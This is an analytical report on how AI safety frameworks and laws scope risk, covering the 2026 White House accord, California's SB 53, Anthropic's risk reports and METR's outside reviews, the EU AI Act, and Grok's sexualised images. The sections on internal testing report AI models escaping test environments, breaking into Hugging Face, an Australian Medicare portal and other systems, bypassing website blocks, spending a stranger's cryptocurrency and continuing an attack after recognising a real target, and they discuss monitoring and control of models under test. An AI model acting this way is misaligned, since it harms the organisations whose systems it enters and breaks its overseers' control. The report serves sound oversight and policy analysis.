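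Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board oversight committee. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for controls on models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This list is wider than the executive order's, and the word "like" allows for other areas, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons, manipulation or fraud.

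The companies largely decide what their auditors will examine. An auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection that a company designed are "operating as intended". If a company filters questions about nerve agents but has nothing to detect voice fraud, the auditor can report how often the filter fails, but has no obvious task that would reveal the missing fraud control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves.

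Those standards could still fill the gap. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. If the standards name the risks that every company must control, auditors can check the controls against those risks, but if they only describe good procedure, each company will keep its own list of risks.

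A wider group may have some influence through the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that the president announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it will work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due at about the same time as the standards, probably too late to shape their first version.

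### Fixed lists or discretion

One argument for listing risks in a statute is certainty. A developer can read California's definition before training a model and know which harms it will have to assess, whereas Axios found companies asking early on whether the models they were building would fall under the federal framework. A statutory list is also hard to shorten quietly, because a developer cannot remove biological weapons from SB 53 the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Elected legislators also have a better claim to decide which dangers matter than a company's safety team or an intelligence official does, and the state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none.

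Lists of risks written into law become outdated, and California made this worse by leaving its definition of catastrophic risk out of the Department of Technology's yearly review, which covers three other definitions. Adding it would take little extra work, because the department already has to study recent evidence and consult outsiders. The legislature would still decide whether to change the definition.

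The omission of diffuse harm is harder to fix, because without a limit like the single-incident rule, almost any popular technology would pose a "catastrophic risk". Criminals use telephones and email, for example, to steal more than $1 billion a year. The rule also lets investigators focus on tracing the causes of a single event. To include fraud, legislators would need a separate test, perhaps one that compares yearly losses with the trend before these models existed, and they would have to decide how much of any increase to attribute to AI.

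Other proposals put less weight on a single disaster. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts proposed in Congress would each let the government block dangerous models, and that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's government was planning tougher rules in November, after an incident whose direct effects the prime minister called minor. That incident would fall far below California's thresholds.

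## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside review

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, who will mostly check controls that the companies designed themselves. Anthropic, one of the six, already had a similar arrangement with METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read and criticise its risk assessments. METR has sometimes disagreed sharply with these assessments, but Anthropic chose which risks they covered before METR reviewed them.

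### What a risk report has to cover

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, was in force when the company published its August report. It requires every report to cover at least four threat models:

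- **Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one.
- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapons:** a model replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.
- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** a model with wide access to sensitive systems commits sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.
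- **Automated research:** a model does the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speeds it up, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research under the fourth heading. It explains that current models are probably strongest there, that progress in AI could speed up all the other dangers, and that AI research is easier to assess than the other fields. The first two are good reasons. The third is the familiar argument for assessing what is easier to measure, and it means nobody has to check whether a model is speeding up work in other fields, such as missile design.

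A report must cover every model that is publicly available as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover an internal model, one that only staff use, if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Greater skill with pathogens is not a reason an internal model must be covered, presumably because outsiders cannot access it.

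Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no minimum number of deaths. Its policy requires each report to state the criteria the company used to choose its threat models. This is more than most developers offer, but the policy does not require Anthropic to explain particular exclusions.

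The policy also handles the "boiling frog" problem better than many others do. Anthropic must describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and must admit when that risk is significant, even if rivals' models add just as much. For new kinds of weapons, it compares what a team could do with the model to what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each release.

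Anthropic can still change the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new kinds of weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the old threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it also meant that the August report assessed models against a threshold the company had relaxed less than three months earlier.

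### Who writes, approves and reviews it

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether it justifies going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally receive it afterwards. Their approval is required only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

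Outside review is compulsory when a model in the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress could double for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. If either condition is unmet, outside review is optional unless the Trust requests one, which it has been able to do since version 3.2 in April.

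Anthropic also picks the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities. That expertise suits the four listed threats, but it also affects what reviewers are likely to notice. An election official or a psychiatrist who studies dependence on chatbots would probably not qualify.

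In a full review, Anthropic must show every section of the report to at least one reviewer, though it may divide the sections among several. It asks reviewers whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree and how to reduce those risks further. It doesn't ask which risks are missing, but reviewers may point them out anyway, because the policy lets them publish anything except confidential information.

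### What the policy leaves to other documents

Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and societal impacts research, and addresses legal duties in separate compliance documents. The four required threat models do not include nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks. They also still omit manipulation, which Anthropic left out in 2025 because the science was immature.

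Surprisingly, Anthropic's policy does not require its risk reports to assess cyberattacks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic therefore took hacking seriously enough to hold back its best product for about four months. The company can voluntarily add threat models to a report, but it can also leave them out of the next one.

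California's law fills part of this gap by covering nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate framework of December 2025. The law also applies to much smaller disasters. The attack on the 40 hospitals could meet California's definition but would hardly destabilise global systems. The state can also enforce the California framework, unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a voluntary commitment.

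Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate to whom Amodei was replying, considers the California framework the weaker document. He objected that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments" (the company's own use of its models). Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's objection matters because Anthropic states in its policy that sabotage by a misaligned model is most likely to be a concern inside major AI companies in the near term. If he is right, Anthropic's detailed commitments on that danger are voluntary.

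### The October review

The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument with eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. Several others are that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned.

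The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means in effect that the analysis has not missed an important way for the harm to happen. Few developers state this openly, and doing so gives reviewers a legitimate way to challenge the section's scope. Anthropic spends about two pages on this claim, compared with about twelve on the claim that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected.

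METR published its review of this section on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes that did not change METR's conclusions.

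These terms were weaker than those Anthropic's policy sets for a full review, because Anthropic held a veto and METR was not free to publish everything that wasn't secret. They also gave METR less information than it had for earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had provided a draft of its own internal critique, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic and colleagues began the October review before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

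METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion while relying mostly on the first layer of its argument. That layer weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges in the section's limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reassuring result in July is weak evidence about a much more capable model the following spring.

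The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was probably the outside review's most useful contribution, because someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Readers who cannot see the examples still have to rely on METR's judgement of them.

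Anthropic had also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to assess how honest the report was. According to iXBT, the model had access to internal documents and found the report mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The criticism agrees with METR's finding that the public version was too reassuring, although it is odd to ask a model to check a report on whether such models can be trusted.

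### Scope that proved too narrow

METR's criticisms of the misalignment section were mostly about the strength of the evidence for a danger Anthropic had already listed. Its criticism of a different section of the February 2026 report was more clearly about scope. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because the argument overlooked the acceleration that could come before full automation.

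In a hypothetical laboratory, models write most of the code and run most of the experiments, but people still choose what to try. A test for full automation would be negative because no model could replace the staff. But if the laboratory progressed twice as fast, safety researchers would have half as long to prepare for the next advances.

METR later investigated this question with far more access, including internal data and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An accompanying report estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible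 for most of the acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" as already crossed. If Anthropic agreed, it would have to commission a full outside review of any significantly redacted report that covered those models.

The outsiders had first criticised a narrow threat model and then produced evidence on the part it neglected. Their criticism may not have prompted the process, since Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had started it earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy.

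He also admitted, "We redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. So the October review was complete but drew on little evidence, while the November work drew on a lot of evidence that the public could not see.

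Anthropic itself found another gap in the scope of its risk assessment. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. There were 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and about 50,000 contractors, according to iXBT. The February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but it downgraded the February verdict and acknowledged that other unknown problems were now more likely.

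An outsider with only the February report could hardly have found this gap, since nothing in it pointed to the contractors. Requesting raw evidence is more likely to reveal such gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its own search had missed, which included a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into outside systems during a test.

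### How far a reviewer can widen the scope

The arrangement has several strengths. METR understands how tests of AI models can mislead, and *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher's account of the 2025 review, describes METR as having no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR told the public that a major section of the report was far from adequate, and Anthropic did not use its veto. The veto still matters, because readers can't know what a reviewer might have written without it.

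A focused review can also be more rigorous than a broad one. METR had a long, explicit argument to examine and could work out which steps supported the conclusion. If Anthropic had asked the same three reviewers to comment on every possible harm from its models, they would probably have written a more superficial review.

Suppose a METR reviewer, while reading about sabotage, had begun to suspect that Anthropic's models were gradually shifting the political opinions of millions of users. The reviewer could have written that Anthropic's internal report ignored manipulation, but would have had no test results or usage records to examine, because the reviewers worked only from that report. Anthropic could have accurately replied that its policy leaves such matters to other documents.

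More access would not have solved this problem. In November METR had interviews and internal data, but it used them to study automated research, which was already on Anthropic's list. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says risk reports are valuable for transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR built its own assessment instead of responding to a company's argument, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. This makes it much easier to add a neglected pathway or setting. Still, METR specialises in the autonomy of AI systems, so it would be unlikely to add voice fraud or emotional dependence.

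With little extra work, Anthropic could make the reviews more useful for scoping by giving reviewers the list of threat models it considered and rejected, with its reasons, and asking which of those decisions they disagree with. It could also invite people from other fields to answer that question, since they would not need to know how to test a model. The present rules let the Trust request a review of a risk report or of particular sections, but the Trust can't easily use this to get an omitted risk reviewed, because the report has no section on it.

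## Models still in internal testing

Most of the rules and frameworks described so far focus on a model's release, on the assumption that a model can do little harm to outsiders while only its developer can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing for hacking skills at the time, so they were aware of the danger, but they had underestimated how early a model could cause harm.

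### The incidents of 2026

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking skills, the models had left an isolated environment and taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was already containing it when OpenAI made contact. The models had also entered four accounts on other online services. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

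The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The models could reach the internet without escaping their test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left access open. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had found all three cases by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

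Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions told the models they had no internet access. That is a fair point about the models' behaviour, although one of them continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The distinction matters less for scoping, because the three organisations lost control of their systems either way.

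On 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach occurred during an internal evaluation, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The incident is easy to mistake for one involving an agent already in use, because Albanese said the agent was researching public medical spending, which sounds like ordinary work for a customer (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

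The agent in the Medicare case was supposed to look things up online, so it did not need to escape containment. It bypassed blocks on a website that had denied it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June and reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The company discovered the breach on 11 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox.

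The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" and the agent's contact with three other government websites "entirely normal". Five days later, OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation (The Korea Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The government's early reassurance probably went too far.

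OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. A developer that leaves staff use out of its assessments therefore loses evidence about risks that will matter after release.

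By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and that the company learned of them or disclosed them months later. On 26 June, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task, which OpenAI discovered in September. The list is probably incomplete. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations and expects its review to take several more months.

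### Why testing seemed safe

Both companies explained afterwards why they had watched their tests less closely than other activities. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on staff use and its most advanced training runs because it considered these the riskiest. It had not monitored every training and test run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic acknowledged that a hacking test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

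Models still in internal testing were excluded on the reasoning that nothing a model does inside a sealed environment can cause harm. This is sound as long as the environment stays sealed, but the companies were testing how well the models could break into and out of computer systems. They could not know whether the environment was strong enough to contain a model until they had tested how capable the model was.

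Developers also switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. In this respect, the models were more dangerous during testing than after release, the opposite of what an assessment timed for release assumes.

### What each set of rules requires before release

Two exclusions in the EU's AI Act apply to unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Article 2(8) exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which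 does not readily describe an accidental break-in.

Some parts of the EU AI Act apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and the developer may learn this before training ends.

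Signatories of the EU Code of Practice accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model lifecycle, including development before release. The Code calls for lighter tests at trigger points that the developer defines, such as an amount of training or a widening of access, while the full procedure, which begins with identifying the risks, is due before the model goes on the market. A signatory could therefore run hundreds of thousands of tests on a model before fully assessing its risks.

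California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

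The law does not require a developer to consider break-ins on the scale of those in 2026, because they fall far below its thresholds for harm. It also does not define "internal use". An engineer who asks a new model to write code is clearly using it, but a developer could argue that running a hacking test on the model does not count as use.

OpenAI takes a narrow view of its duties in the compliance document it published in May 2026, less than two months before the Hugging Face disclosure. The document covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. The California law gives circumventing oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, whereas OpenAI treats it as the only one in scope. OpenAI also writes that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's lifecycle, which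 is weaker than the commitment in the Code. An outsider reading the document in June could not have told whether it applied to a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

### The dispute over EU law

The case against applying the AI Act to these tests is that lawmakers wrote it mainly to regulate products on the EU market, and exempted research so that developers could experiment before they had a product. On this view, a laboratory prototype is not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, so the duties attached to such models do not apply. "Development" in Article 55 then refers to the development of models that later reach the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act, so incidents in controlled tests may escape regulation. He also finds the EU's platform law of limited help,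 because it applies to a regulated service and not to a separate internal model.

Another reason for the exemption is practical. Developers run hacking tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, and they might run fewer if each test required a full assessment first.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official has proposed a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. This would let officials act when outsiders are harmed, but it is a poor basis for a duty to assess risk, because an Act that applies only after an escape does not require the developer to consider beforehand whether the model might escape. The exemption also depends on whether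 a model has been placed on the market, and it is hard to argue that a company does this by losing control of the model.

People familiar with the Commission's plans described to Bloomberg a stronger argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* likewise cites the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risks from development. This reading gives effect to the word "development" and fits the Code's language about the whole lifecycle, but the definition that excludes prototypes remains an obstacle.

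The Commission may not need to settle that question for every model. OpenAI described only the prototype as pre-release and said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, the exemption for testing before release should not cover tests of that model, though OpenAI might reply that it tested a version with fewer refusals than the one it sold. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the company did not say whether it tested the two named models before or after their release. A court could therefore find that the Act covers some of these incidents and not others, even though the organisations affected could not have told them apart.

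### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission knew about the July incidents before the public did. Both companies had informed it privately, according to an official cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, and the Office then sent both companies requests for information. According to Punto Informatico, the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

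KultureGeek reports that the Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were, which affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments. The question about risk assessments is closer to scoping than anything known to be in the requests the AI Office sent to developers in August. The two developers' replies arrived on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. The timing of the July break-ins could become another point of dispute, because they happened after the Act's duties for these models began but before the Commission could enforce them.

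The US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An investigation would let the agency examine the incident without first deciding whether a law on AI models covers unreleased ones.

### Pauses and new reviews

OpenAI corrected its scope in stages. In August, it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It extended its monitoring to all training of that kind and to all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. This substantial expense helps explain why a company would prefer to monitor only the runs it considers riskiest.

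On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss one of the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. The company also found similar earlier cases in which the system had underrated the severity. So OpenAI had extended its monitoring to training runs, but its procedures for acting on what it found were still too slow.

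OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that training restarted on 1 October and that models now practise on a stored copy of the web. The company will not resume training the model involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, during its checks, OpenAI had other AI agents attack the few services that still gave models limited internet access, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. These tests examined the laboratory itself as a source of risk, which the earlier assessments had largely failed to do.

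In November, OpenAI described a model's life as three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This approach suits the incidents much better than a single assessment before release. The review before staff use could also catch failures like those OpenAI found in its long-running agent, if the new tests work.

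Anthropic's main changes are two delays. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November the company postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment.

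The 14-day wait gives staff time to study a model before it helps build its successor. But it includes only ten business days, half of what the EU Code's drafters recommend for most evaluations. The wait also does not apply to research on alignment, security and safety, so agents can start that work immediately. An agent doing security research may need as much access to tools and internal systems as one doing capabilities research, and could break into systems just as easily.

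### Gaps that remain

Outsiders still have few ways to check the new practices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original training date and the delay, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The article accepts that some postponement probably happened, because Anthropic also described one in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. OpenAI's reviews are similarly limited, because the company gave no outside body the power to stop a model from moving to the next stage.

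A model also has to pass the new reviews only when it leaves research, but the July break-ins and the September incident all happened during research. OpenAI now relies on isolation and monitoring during that stage, which is reasonable because nobody can test a model before it exists. But developers could decide before training which accidents the laboratory must be able to withstand, and publish that list. Neither the AI Act nor California's law clearly requires this for accidents as small as those of 2026.

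Testing contractors are another weak point. Anthropic's three cases arose in or around Irregular's test environments, and Virkkunen mentioned independent evaluators among the organisations whose agents had caused incidents. The duties in the AI Act and SB 53 fall on developers. A developer can write security requirements into its contracts, as Anthropic plans to do more rigorously, but a regulator that inspects only developers may not see the contractors' test environments, where further accidents could happen.

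People affected by an incident depend heavily on the developer to tell them about it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Its officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but did not disclose this because they did not consider it a security incident. OpenAI has since begun to publish reports under a new voluntary framework that includes unauthorised behaviour short of a breach. The company decides which behaviour qualifies.

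Amodei has proposed laws that would go further. They would require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and would put evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. He would also block the training of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Evaluators inside a company could examine a prototype long before the company decided whether to release it, and could ask about test environments that it had not thought to include in its report.

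## Grok's sexualised images and the EU's platform law

The harm from the chatbot Grok came from a released product and happened in public, unlike the break-ins of 2026. From late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok to undress or sexualise real women and children in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. It had published a safety framework, but none of the tests in it concerned such images.

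### What happened and how many images there were

Grok has its own account on X, where anyone could ask it to change a photograph and it would post the result publicly. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature for editing real photos to 29 December. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

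They ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models for their New York Times investigation, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher number. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few of these,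 sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH included men and children, and it counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that a third study, by the research group AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images. None of these figures shows how many images were illegal or made without consent, because software can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed. But even the lowest estimate is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak.

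X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

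### What xAI's framework covered

The 20 August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework discussed two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Under malicious use, it focused on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Its two numerical limits allowed a model's release only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

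Even a million fake nudes would fall far below those levels of harm, because they cause no deaths or property damage. The only part of the framework that might have applied was a "basic refusal policy", under which models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. A request to undress a child in a photograph surely qualifies. But xAI's benchmarks for misuse covered virology, weapons knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, so a model could pass all of them without anyone checking how it handled photographs. The outside experts xAI named as helping to identify dangerous steps were also specialists in biological and chemical weapons.

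In its framework, xAI presented X as an aid to safety. It wrote that Grok was open to public scrutiny on the platform, and that the company monitored these interactions and responded rapidly to risks. During the surge, the public saw the problem at once, but X imposed its first limit eight days after Musk's post.

xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December, one day after the editing feature arrived. It kept the two categories and replaced the figure of 100 deaths with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which doesn't cover sexual images either. Such a narrow focus was ordinary for the industry, as Stelling and colleagues found.

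### What the Digital Services Act requires

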